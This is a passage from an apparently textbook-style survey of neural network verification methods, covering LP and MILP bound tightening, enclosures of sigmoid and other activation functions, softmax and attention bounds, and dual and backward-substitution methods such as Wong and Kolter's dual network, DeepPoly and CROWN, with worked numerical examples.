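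Looseness accumulates in the same way. Suppose that the small network had a second hidden layer with a neuron whose pre-activation is a1 + a2 − 2. Since a1 + a2 never exceeds 2, this neuron never turns on. What a verifier can establish depends on how it bounded a1 + a2:

| Method | Bounds on a1 + a2 − 2 | Largest error | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LP with triangles | −2 to 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
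| Interval arithmetic | −2 to 2 | 1 | 2 |

Because of the triangles in the first layer, a neuron that is always off looks unstable, so it is also given a triangle, which loosens the bounds in the third layer. Salman and colleagues list this among the main sources of error in such relaxations and warn that it can be a problem for very deep networks.

Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, measured how loose the LP bounds are in practice. They trained 96 digit classifiers and computed each neuron's bounds by both LP and MILP, which gives exact bounds if it finishes. The two sets of bounds were very similar overall, and the LPs took much less time. But the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, and in a network with ten hidden layers one LP bound was twice the MILP bound.

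Badilla and colleagues then used both sets of bounds, and a third set from a very crude formula, to solve verification problems with a one-hour limit. They fully solved the most problems with the MILP bounds, which also did best on the deepest networks. The LP bounds brought more problems to within 1% of the optimum overall. On shallow networks, the crude bounds did as well as the others. They suggest using crude bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers.

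### Adding the negated property

Ehlers tightened the bounds further by assuming that a counterexample exists. He added the negated property to the LP as a constraint, then minimised and maximised each neuron's value. Each bound has to hold only for possible counterexamples, so it can be much tighter.

This is enough to prove the property of the small network. A counterexample would need y ≤ 0, which means a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. The triangles allow at most x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5. Since x2 is at least −1, z1 = x1 + x2 is at least −0.5, and by symmetry so is z2. Both lower bounds have risen from −2 to −0.5, while the upper bounds are still 2. The new upper lines are

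a1 ≤ 0.8·z1 + 0.4 and a2 ≤ 0.8·z2 + 0.4,

and their sum gives

a1 + a2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

A counterexample needs 2.5, so there is none. The verifier has proved the property without examining any of the four on/off patterns separately.

The new bounds do not hold over the whole square, where z1 can fall to −2, so a verifier must discard them before it checks another property, such as the comparison with a different class.

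Repeating the procedure proves the small network's property for every radius below 1.25, which is the exact distortion. It takes two rounds at radius 1 and five at radius 1.2. This result is not guaranteed for larger networks, because the bounds can stop improving while many neurons are still unstable.

Before searching over neuron states, Ehlers's tool, Planet, repeats the rounds until the total change in the bounds falls below 1.0. On very large networks, it also stops the rounds once it has made 5,000 updates and updated every neuron at least three times. The 1.0 threshold is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the values in the network.

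### What the LPs cost

Each round takes two LPs per neuron, or 600 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports the same count and notes that the computation scales badly for deep and large networks. If the network is processed layer by layer, the LPs within a layer are independent, so Salman and colleagues could spread them over a cluster of 1,000 machines. Tjeng and colleagues solve fewer LPs by running them only for neurons that interval arithmetic cannot prove stable.

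Most verifiers now avoid these LPs. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), they bound the neurons by passing linear bounds or simple shapes through the network, which takes less computation than solving an LP for each neuron.

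## Replacing smooth activation functions by linear pieces

A ReLU consists of two straight lines, so a verifier can describe it exactly by distinguishing two cases. Many networks have curved activation functions instead. The classic example is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4. No finite number of straight lines reproduces a curve. A verifier that works with linear constraints must therefore enclose it, and some error remains however many cases it distinguishes.

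### Boxes around the sigmoid

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) verified a trained network in this way, to their knowledge for the first time. They checked that the output of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons stays between two limits for every input in a box.

They cut the z-axis into cells of width p. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so σ rises by at most p/4 within a cell, and a cell that starts at z = c gets a box from σ(c) to σ(c) + p/4. In each flat tail, a single box of height p/4 at the bottom or top is enough. The boxes have level tops and bottoms, so the enclosure does not capture how the output depends on z within a cell. With p = 0.5, every box is 0.125 high. This fits well between 0 and 0.5, where σ rises by 0.122, but less well between 1 and 1.5, where it rises by 0.087.

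The verification is a loop:

1. Replace every sigmoid by its boxes for the current p.
2. Ask HySAT, an SMT solver, for an input and a value in each neuron's box that together push the output past a limit. If there are none, the property holds for the real network.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on the solver's input. If its output also breaks the limit, the property is false.
4. If it does not, the counterexample exists only in the abstraction. Divide p by 1.1 and start again.

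Replacing the small network's ReLUs with sigmoids gives an example of the loop. The property to prove is that a1 + a2 stays below 1.6 on the square. The true maximum is 1.462, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both pre-activations are 1. With p = 0.5, the box above z = 1 reaches up to 0.856, so the solver can report a sum of 1.712 at this input. The real network's sum there is below 1.6, so p is lowered to 0.455. The largest sum the relaxation allows is then 1.653, which is still too high. In the third round, p is 0.413 and the sum cannot exceed 1.598, which proves the property.

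Pulina and Tacchella call this counterexample-triggered refinement, because a false counterexample triggers the refinement but does not direct it, so p shrinks for all neurons alike. A smaller p does not give a tighter enclosure at every point, although they state that it always does. At z = 1, the box runs from 0.731 to 0.856 for p = 0.5 and from 0.713 to 0.826 for p = 0.455. The lower edge drops because dividing p by 1.1 moves the cell boundaries.

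### The robot arm

The test case was a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training positions lay within 0.35 m of the centre, and the network's outputs were supposed to stay within the same limits. By ordinary standards the network was accurate, with a typical error of 0.024 m.

| Limits on the output | Result | Rounds | Total time |
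|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.35 m | violated | 8 | 1.95 s |
| ±0.45 m | violated | 9 | 3.15 s |
| ±0.55 m | violated | 12 | 6.87 s |
| ±0.575 m | proved | 11 | 6.16 s |
| ±0.6 m | proved | 1 | 0.79 s |
| ±0.65 m | proved | 1 | 0.80 s |

The tightest limits that the tool could prove are 64% wider than the desired ones. This is due to the network rather than the enclosure, since a real input takes the output beyond 0.55 m. The method located the network's true limit to within 2.5 cm. The two hardest questions were those closest to this limit, and p had fallen to about 0.19 by the end of the proof for ±0.575 m.

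One might think of starting with a small p to save rounds. For the limits ±0.65 m, which p = 0.5 already settles, this proved very expensive:

| p | Variables in the solver | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 27 hours |

The number of variables grows in proportion to 1/p, but the solving time grows much faster because the solver has to consider combinations of cells, with one cell for each neuron.

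Pulina and Tacchella also used the false counterexamples to repair the network. They took one from the check of ±0.575 m, used a simulator to compute the correct position, and retrained the network with this example added to the training data. The new network stayed within ±0.4 m, and adding a second example reduced this to ±0.355 m. For comparison, they trained ten networks with a random extra example in the first round, and the best of these reached only ±0.47 m.

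A simulator is rarely available, because networks are most useful where nobody knows the function they should learn. An automatic version of the repair therefore labels each false counterexample with the network's own output. It reached ±0.45 m. However, retraining is not guaranteed to help. In some cases, adding one example made previously proved limits unprovable. Each retrained network also needs its own proof.

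The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* points out that one could more simply ensure this particular property by clipping any output beyond the limits. Neither clipping nor a proof that the output stays in range makes the prediction correct.

In a follow-up, *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the leading SMT solvers on problems of this kind and presented these problems as an outstanding challenge. Solvers of that time could handle at most about 20 hidden neurons when given a whole network as one formula.

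Later work tried to refine more selectively. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) extended NeVer2, a tool modelled on the 2010 one but built for ReLU networks. The extended tool encloses each unstable neuron in a triangle and looks for an input that comes close to violating the property. It then ranks the neurons by the area of their triangles and by their influence on the output at that input, and splits the highest-ranked ones into on and off cases. In the paper's experiments, this did not improve on the tool's existing method.

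### Intervals instead of pieces

An SMT solver can also handle the sigmoid directly. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) used iSAT3, a successor of HySAT. iSAT3 keeps an interval for every variable and uses each equation to narrow the intervals in both directions. For instance, if a = σ(z) and a lies between 0.5 and 0.9, then z lies between 0 and 2.2. When no interval can be narrowed further, the solver splits one in two and examines the halves. It may end with a tiny box that could contain a solution, without establishing whether it does.

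Scheibler and colleagues' network, which Ehlers says has 26 nodes, controls a cart that has to balance a pole. Every 20 milliseconds it outputs a force, and the equations of motion give the next position and angle. To check several steps, they copied the network and the equations once per step. Within a limit of 900 seconds, the solver could check three steps, or 60 milliseconds of motion, for the simpler of two properties.

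Most of the solver's work went into intermediate results, because it treated each as a separate variable and often narrowed the same variable's interval repeatedly. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added functions that compute an interval for the controller's output, or for the cart's next state, in a single pass. This left five variables per step, and the solver now finished three steps in 0.4 seconds and 500 steps in 75 seconds. However, the intervals widened so much over 500 steps that the calculation needed 1,024-bit precision, and the authors stress that the method still handled only basic safety properties.

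Linear pieces are not necessarily the better choice for a solver of this type, either. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) gave the related solver iSAT a dedicated rule for narrowing intervals through a sigmoid, and compared it with building the sigmoid from basic arithmetic operations and with approximating it. The approximation clearly performed worst. Linear and mixed-integer solvers have no such rules, so linear pieces are the natural way to represent curves in them.

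### Sloped pieces and their error

Sloped pieces fit a curve far better than boxes. Join the two ends of a piece of width h by a straight line, the chord. At distance s from the left end, the gap between the curve and the chord equals s·(h − s)/2 times the size of the second derivative at some point of the piece. The product s·(h − s) is at most h²/4, which it reaches in the middle, so

error ≤ h²·max|σ''|/8.

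For the sigmoid, σ'' = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). Its absolute value is greatest at z ≈ ±1.32, where it equals 1/(6√3), or about 0.096.

| Width h | Height of a box, h/4 | Largest error of a chord |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.00075 |

Halving the width of each piece halves the height of a box but quarters the error of a chord. Covering the range from −6 to 6 with an error of 0.003 takes 24 chords or about 1,000 boxes. The hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped activation function, needs narrower pieces for the same error. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, its second derivative is up to eight times as large, and so is the chord error for a given width.

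The chords alone approximate the network but do not enclose it, so a property proved for the approximate network may not hold for the original. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 1 and 1.5 and its output must stay below 0.81. The chord from z = 1 to z = 2 is 0.806 at z = 1.5, so the approximate network satisfies the property, but the real neuron outputs 0.818 at that point and violates it.

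Shifting the chords repairs this. To the right of 0 the sigmoid bends downwards, so each chord lies below the curve and is a valid lower bound. Raising it by h²·max|σ''|/8 gives a valid upper bound. To the left of 0 the curve bends upwards, so the chord is the upper bound, and lowering it by the same amount gives the lower bound. If 0 is a breakpoint, each piece bends in only one direction. In the example, the shift is 0.012, which raises the upper bound at z = 1.5 to 0.818 and removes the false proof.

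Neighbouring pieces may need different shifts, which leaves small jumps where they meet. These jumps are harmless as long as both bounds hold at every point. Alternatively, one can leave the chords unshifted and require a larger margin at the output. With one hidden layer, an error of at most δ per neuron changes the output by at most δ times the sum of the absolute output weights. In deeper networks the errors pass through further weights and activation functions, so the margin is harder to compute.

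Curved pieces are another option. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, needed an enclosure of the arctangent, which is also S-shaped. For z between −1 and 1 they used a formula from signal processing,

arctan(z) ≈ (π/4)·z + 0.273·z·(1 − |z|),

whose error is below 0.0038. At z = 0.5 it gives 0.461, and the true value is 0.464. For larger z they introduced a variable w with w·z = 1 and used arctan(z) = π/2 − arctan(w); negative z works the same way with −π/2. The known error turns the approximation into a lower and an upper bound, so the result remains valid.

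About ten chords would give the same accuracy between −1 and 1. Cheng and colleagues use fewer pieces, but they still need 0/1 variables to indicate whether z is positive or negative and whether it is small or large. The terms z² and w·z also make the constraints quadratic, so the problem is no longer a MILP.

### Many pieces or a single pair of lines

With several pieces per neuron, the solver has to know which one applies. Let the breakpoints be t0 < t1 < ... < tn. On piece k, let mk be the slope, and let ck and dk be the constants of the lower and upper lines. Give each piece a variable bk that is 0 or 1 and a variable vk for its share of z:

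b1 + ... + bn = 1

z = v1 + ... + vn

tk−1·bk ≤ vk ≤ tk·bk for every k

sum of (mk·vk + ck·bk) ≤ a ≤ sum of (mk·vk + dk·bk)

Exactly one bk is 1. The third line forces all other shares to 0, so vk equals z and must lie in piece k. The last line puts a between the two bounding lines of that piece. If the solver allows fractional values of bk, the constraints describe the convex hull of all the pieces.

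This can reach any desired accuracy, but it needs many 0/1 variables. A network with 3,000 sigmoid neurons and 24 pieces per neuron would need 72,000. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) also divides curved activation functions into linear pieces, but keeps the same pieces throughout. The paper acknowledges that sigmoid and tanh networks may need a refinement to improve the computed ranges.

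At the other extreme, a verifier can use a single line above the curve and a single line below it over the whole interval from l to u. This takes no 0/1 variables, and the cost of bounding the network grows only moderately with its size. The error depends on how wide the interval is. For the sigmoid, with the best pair of lines in terms of area:

| Interval for z | Range of σ | Vertical distance between the lines |
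|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.76 | 0.055 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.32 |

The pair of lines is very accurate on the narrow intervals, where the sigmoid is almost straight, but on the wide ones the gap between the lines is about a third of the function's full range.

### Chords and tangents

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, worked out which lines leave the smallest area between line and curve. The area under a line over an interval is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best upper line is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. For an S-shaped function there are three cases:

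- If the chord between the two ends of the curve lies above the curve, the chord is best. This happens when the chord's slope is no greater than the slope of the curve at u.
- Otherwise, try the tangent at the midpoint. It touches the curve there, so no valid line can be lower at that point. The tangent is valid if it is not below the curve at l.
- If neither works, the best line passes through the left end of the curve and touches the curve further right.

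The lower line follows by symmetry.

Take a sigmoid neuron with z between −1 and 4. The tangent at the midpoint, 1.5, is at 0.44 when z = −1, above the curve's 0.27, so it is a valid upper line. The chord is the best lower line. If z is between −2 and 2, the chord crosses the curve and the tangent at 0 falls below the curve at the left end, so the third case applies. The point of contact then has no closed formula. Henriksen and Lomuscio start at u and repeatedly move to the point where the curve's slope equals that of the line from the left end to the current point. The points are 2, 1.07, 0.92 and 0.917. The tangent at each one is a valid upper line, so the verifier can stop after any step without risking a false proof.

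With the constants rounded outwards, so that both bounds stay valid, the resulting lines are

0.4725 + 0.2041·z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.5275 + 0.2041·z.

In the small network with sigmoids, adding the two upper lines gives a1 + a2 ≤ 1.055 + 0.4082·x1 ≤ 1.464, while the true maximum is 1.462. One pair of lines per neuron is enough to prove what took three rounds with boxes. But it helps here that the lines touch the curve close to z = 1, where the maximum lies.

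Henriksen and Lomuscio's tool, VeriNet, proved robustness for clearly more images than DeepPoly on digit classifiers with 3,000 sigmoid or tanh neurons. DeepPoly also uses chords and tangents but does not choose the best ones, and Henriksen and Lomuscio consider VeriNet's better lines the most likely reason for the difference. VeriNet can also split a neuron's interval in two, at the point where the function is halfway between its values at the two ends, and compute new lines for each part.

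Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes its relaxation error, so VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks. A sigmoid stays curved however many times it is split, so VeriNet is sound but not complete for sigmoid networks. The first split may also help little. For example, splitting the interval from −2 to 2 at 0 reduces the total area between the bounding lines only from 0.22 to 0.16, because the sigmoid is already close to straight there.

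### Activation functions of other shapes

Many recent networks use activation functions that are neither piecewise linear nor S-shaped. One example is the GELU, which is common in transformers and multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It falls slightly below 0 for negative z before levelling off, so the rules for S-shaped functions do not apply.

Verifiers have dealt with such functions either one at a time, with lines that an expert derived by hand, or by breaking them into simpler operations. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replaced both with a general method, SLiR. It fixes a slope m and then shifts the line until it encloses the function f:

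upper line: m·z + the maximum of f(z) − m·z between l and u

lower line: m·z + the minimum of f(z) − m·z between l and u

With a suitable offset, a line of any slope can bound the activation function from above or below on an interval. For the GELU between −2 and 2, a slope of 0.5 gives the upper line 0.5·z + 0.955 and the lower line 0.5·z. A slope of 0 gives the lower line −0.17, which is much tighter than 0.5·z at z = −2 and much looser at z = 2. Which line gives the tighter bound on the output depends on the rest of the network, so SLiR adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten that bound.

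The maximum and minimum must be exact or err on the safe side. For the sigmoid, tanh and some others, a formula gives the points where the curve has slope m, and SLiR only has to compare these with the two ends. For the GELU and others without such a formula it works in three steps:

1. It fits a piecewise-linear function to the curve, with pieces as long as the desired accuracy allows.
2. It shifts each piece up and down until the pieces enclose the curve.
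3. It uses this enclosure in place of the curve whenever it needs a maximum or minimum, which then lies at the end of a piece.

The second step needs a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function never changes by more than L times the change in z. From any computed point, the function can fall no faster than a line of slope L. Lines from neighbouring points meet in a V, and the Vs form a sawtooth that never rises above the function. SLiR computes the function at the lowest tip, which replaces that V with two shallower ones, and repeats this until the sawtooth is close enough. It does this computationally intensive work once, before optimising the slope, rather than for every slope it tries.

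Some slopes are never useful, because a line with another slope is at least as good everywhere in the interval. Kern and colleagues exclude them by computing the convex hull of the function's graph and allowing only slopes between the smallest and largest slopes on the hull's upper or lower edge. Without this restriction, the number of proofs on one group of networks fell from 86 to 79.

They tested SLiR on image classifiers with six activation functions. The digit classifiers had to withstand changes of 8 grey levels out of 255. For 100 images per network, the numbers of proofs were:

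| Activation function | No counterexample found | SLiR | α-CROWN | Example-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Swish, z·σ(z) | 86 | 76 | 47 | 74 |
| Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) | 92 | 66 | 6 | 28 |
| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 95 | 86 | 9 | 11 |
| AtanSq, arctan(z)² − z | 88 | 25 | 3 | 16 |
| LogLog, 1 − e^(−e^z) | 85 | 32 | failed | not supported |

The first column of numbers gives an upper limit on what any verifier could prove. The competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on the bounding method α-CROWN, which also optimises its lines. The example-guided method computes good lines in advance. Kern and colleagues report up to 7.8 times as many proofs as earlier methods, with the largest gain for LiSHT, where the count is 86 against 11.

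That factor is exceptional. SLiR proved five more properties for the GELU, for which α-CROWN has hand-made lines. On a sigmoid network both methods proved 33 properties, but SLiR took about 5,000 seconds and α-CROWN took 3,200. The large gains come from functions that α-CROWN has to break into simpler operations. The practical advantage of SLiR may be that it saves labour. For the functions that both tools support, SLiR needs 154 lines of code and α-CROWN needs 1,340.

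Verification remains much harder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of only one grey level, SLiR proved 21 of the 60 GELU cases without a known counterexample, and α-CROWN proved 14. Neither proved any of the LiSHT cases.

### Softmax and products in transformers

Classifiers often end in a softmax, which turns the scores z1, ..., zn into probabilities:

pi = e^(zi) / (e^(z1) + ... + e^(zn)).

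As long as the property only compares classes, no enclosure is necessary. Cheng and colleagues use the fact that, for any α > 0,

pi ≥ α·pj exactly when zi ≥ zj + ln(α).

The denominator is the same on both sides and cancels. In their example, the scores −1, 2 and 3 give the probabilities 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. To prove that the third class is always at least twice as probable as the second, a verifier only has to show that the third score always exceeds the second by at least 0.693.

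This does not work for the softmax functions inside a transformer. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions in the input by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is a weighted sum of further vectors, the values. The output depends on the weights themselves, and the queries, keys, weights and values all vary with the input.

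A verifier can break the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and enclose each separately. How it writes the formula makes a difference. Take two scores that each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the usual formula puts the first weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(z1) gives

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(z2 − z1)),

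which is the sigmoid of z1 − z2. Interval arithmetic on this version gives 0.27 to 0.73, which is exact. The same rewriting works for any number of independent scores, because each score then enters only through differences.

Separate bounds still don't capture that the weights add up to 1. If both values are 5, the output of the layer is always 5, but bounding each weight between 0.27 and 0.73 gives output bounds of 2.7 and 7.3. An LP can include the equation p1 + p2 = 1 and recover the exact answer, but a method that keeps only one line above and one below each quantity cannot.

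For a product x·y with x between lx and ux and y between ly and uy, linear bounds follow from multiplying differences that cannot be negative. Expanding (x − lx)·(y − ly) ≥ 0, for example, gives

x·y ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

The other three combinations of bounds give a second lower constraint and two upper constraints. Together, the four inequalities form the McCormick envelope, which describes the convex hull of the product. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges, (ux − lx)·(uy − ly)/4, and occurs when both factors are at their midpoints.

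The same formula helps to explain why α-CROWN did so badly on LiSHT, which is z·tanh(z). Bounding this as a product of two separate factors loses the fact that z and tanh(z) always have the same sign. For z between −1 and 1, the envelope allows any value from −0.76 to 0.76 when both factors are 0, although the function is 0 there and never negative. SLiR avoids this by treating LiSHT as one function of z. It cannot do the same for attention, where the factors depend on different combinations of inputs.

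An attention score adds up many such products. With vectors of 64 entries and the usual division by √64 = 8, if each entry varies over an interval of width w, the score can be wrong by up to 2·w². This bound is 0.02 for w = 0.1 and 2 for w = 1. An error of 2 changes the exponential of the score by a factor of 7.4, even before the verifier encloses the softmax.

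## Solving the relaxed problem fast: dual bounds and backward substitution

Bounding each neuron with two LPs soon becomes impractical, because real networks can have millions of neurons, as Salman and colleagues point out. General LP solvers also gain little from graphics processors (GPUs), as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete*.

Solving LPs is slow even for small image classifiers. Weng and colleagues found it infeasible to solve them for every neuron of a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 neurons. An LP method that needed less computation took 20.8 seconds per image. Their method, Fast-Lin, took 0.156 seconds and certified a radius only 9% smaller. With Euclidean distance, the LP method took 195 seconds and Fast-Lin took 0.128 seconds. The LP methods were unusable above 4,000 neurons, while Fast-Lin could handle more than 10,000 within tens of seconds on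 a single processor core.

Fast-Lin and related methods save this time by solving the LP only approximately. This is safe only if the approximate solution still gives a valid lower bound on y. A point inside the relaxation doesn't give one, because if a solver stops early at a point where y = 0.3, the minimum over the relaxation may still be negative. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, since its value is never above that minimum.

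### A bound from any choice of multipliers

Each inequality constraint of the LP can be written as g ≥ 0 and given a multiplier λ ≥ 0. At any point that satisfies the constraint, subtracting λ·g from the objective cannot increase it. We can do this for all the difficult constraints, drop them, and minimise the new objective over the simple set defined by the remaining constraints, such as a box. The result is a lower bound on the original minimum for any such multipliers. Equations work the same way, except that their multipliers may have either sign.

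In the small network, y = 2.5 − a1 − a2, and the difficult constraints are the upper lines a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. With the same multiplier λ for both, and z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the new objective is

2.5 − 2λ − (1 − λ)·(a1 + a2) − λ·x1.

If a1 and a2 now vary freely between 0 and 2, and x1 between −1 and 1, the worst case has each variable at one end of its range.

| λ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
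| 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.2 | −1.1 |

All four bounds are valid. A multiplier of 0 drops the upper lines and gives the interval bound, while 1 gives the exact LP value. The best multipliers always give the LP value, a result in LP theory called strong duality.

A proof often doesn't need the best multipliers. On the smaller box of radius 0.7, λ = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.05. This is below the LP value of 0.4 but still above 0, so it proves the property.

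### Wong and Kolter's dual network

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) showed how to find good multipliers without a solver, in one pass through the network from output to input.

Suppose that the expression to be bounded from below contains a term g·a, where a is the output of an unstable neuron. The triangle gives three constraints on a, and the multipliers should make a cancel, so that only the pre-activation z remains:

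- If g is negative, give the upper line the multiplier |g|. This replaces g·a by g·u·(z − l)/(u − l).
- If g is positive, divide it between the two lower edges, with α·g for a ≥ z and (1 − α)·g for a ≥ 0, where α is any number from 0 to 1. This replaces g·a by α·g·z.

Using the upper line and a lower edge together would gain nothing, because they meet only at an end of the interval.

Next, replace z by the weighted sum that defines it, which turns the expression into one about the previous layer. The whole pass alternates between two steps. An affine layer multiplies the vector of coefficients by the transposed weight matrix, and a ReLU layer multiplies each coefficient g by a factor:

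| Neuron | Factor |
|---|---|
| always off | 0 |
| always on | 1 |
| unstable, g < 0 | u/(u − l) |
| unstable, g > 0 | α |

The biases add constants along the way. Each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient also costs |g| times the largest error of its triangle. At the input, the expression is a constant plus g·x, and its minimum over a box of radius ε around x0 is

constant + g·x0 − ε·(|g1| + |g2| + ...).

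Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, uses the same transposed matrices but only the factors 0 and 1. Because of this similarity, Wong and Kolter call their version a dual network. They set α to u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best value, which makes the factor independent of the sign of g and the pass linear.

The pass needs the bounds l and u for every neuron. Wong and Kolter compute these with the same formula, one layer at a time, treating each neuron as if it were the output. Most of the computation goes into one pass through the network for each input coordinate, or 784 passes for a digit image, and a further pass for each unstable neuron, starting at its layer. They described computing these bounds as the part of their method that scales worst, and considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs.

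The relaxation can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. In a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and an input box of radius 0.05, the first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85. Interval arithmetic gave bounds of −11.68 and 13.47, while the relaxation's bounds were close to the true range.

Their main result concerned a convolutional digit classifier that they had trained to optimise this bound. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise its test error above 5.82%. Projected gradient descent raised the error from 1.80% to 4.11%. The only comparable guarantee at the time was an error bound of 35%. For the same architecture after ordinary training, the bound was 100%, so the method could not certify any test image at that radius. The attack succeeded on 81.68% of the images, which left about 18% undecided.

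### The dual of the original problem

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) apply multipliers without first relaxing the activation functions. They keep the exact equation a = h(z), where h can be any activation function, and move it into the objective together with the equations of the affine layers. The original problem is not convex, but every choice of multipliers still gives a valid bound because the proof does not require convexity.

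Once the multipliers are fixed, no term links one neuron to another. Each a goes to one end of its range, and each z requires minimising a function of the form

μ·z − λ·h(z), for z between l and u.

For a ReLU, the minimum is at l, 0 or u, so three evaluations are enough. For a sigmoid, the verifier compares the values at the two ends with those at up to two points in between, which a formula gives. It does not have to construct lines around the curve.

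In the small network, setting λ = 1 for both neurons makes a1 and a2 cancel and leaves

2.5 + (μ·z1 − max(0, z1)) + (μ·z2 − max(0, z2)) − 2μ·x1.

With μ = 0.5, each bracket is at least −1 and the last term is at least −1, so the bound is −0.5, the LP value again. With μ = 0.4, the bound is −0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's LP, which explains the agreement at μ = 0.5. Salman and colleagues later extended this result to other activation functions.

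Finding the best multipliers is an unconstrained convex problem, which a subgradient method (gradient descent for functions with kinks) can solve. The method is "anytime", meaning that the current multipliers give a valid bound whenever it stops, so a verifier can stop as soon as the bound is good enough for a proof.

Dvijotham and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong class. For changes of up to 2 grey levels, their upper bounds on the error under attack nearly matched the error that an actual attack achieved on digit classifiers with sigmoid and tanh neurons. They also reported what they believed were the first non-trivial guarantees for CIFAR-10, although they described the classifier itself as rather poor. Wong and Kolter's guarantees covered much larger changes, about 26 grey levels, but only on networks trained using their bound.

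*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) then introduced a new dual. It proves that, for ReLU networks, any set of Dvijotham and colleagues' multipliers gives a bound at least as tight in the new dual as in theirs. The method can also be stopped at any time and still give a valid bound.

### Backward substitution

Backward substitution gives the same kind of bound without using duality. The method assigns every neuron one line below its activation function and one line above it. To bound an expression from below, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper line. It then substitutes the weighted sums for the pre-activations and repeats with the previous layer. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) gives this rule for the verifier DeepPoly, which stores two numbers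 and two linear expressions for each neuron.

In the small network, a1 and a2 both have negative coefficients in y, so we replace each with its upper line, which gives y ≥ 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2.

Using the bounds z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2 at this point would give −1.5, no better than interval arithmetic. One more substitution replaces z1 + z2 by 2·x1:

y ≥ 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

This is the LP value, obtained without an LP solver. The bound improves because x2 cancels, which can only happen once the expression is written in terms of the inputs that the neurons share. Substituting further back does not always improve the bound, so DeepPoly, as Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, computes a candidate bound at every layer on the way back and keeps the best.

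The last step also has a closed formula for other distances. For a ball of radius ε in Euclidean distance, ε multiplies the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. If distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, ε multiplies the largest absolute coefficient. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies the procedure, with the general formula, to networks that encode data for transmission.

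### Choosing the lower line

For an unstable ReLU, the fast verifiers all use the triangle's upper line. They differ in the slope α of the lower line, α·z. Any α from 0 to 1 is valid, and it is the same α as in Wong and Kolter's dual.

Fast-Lin sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The upper and lower bounds on the output then have the same coefficients, so one backward pass yields both. Wong and Kolter make the same choice, and Weng and colleagues note that the two methods compute neuron bounds by the same procedure, although they are derived differently. Salman and colleagues put DeepZ in the same group, a method that encloses the network's values in zonotopes, which are shapes whose faces come in parallel pairs.

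Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel. Their method, CROWN, picks the lower line that leaves the least area between itself and the ReLU. That area is

α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2,

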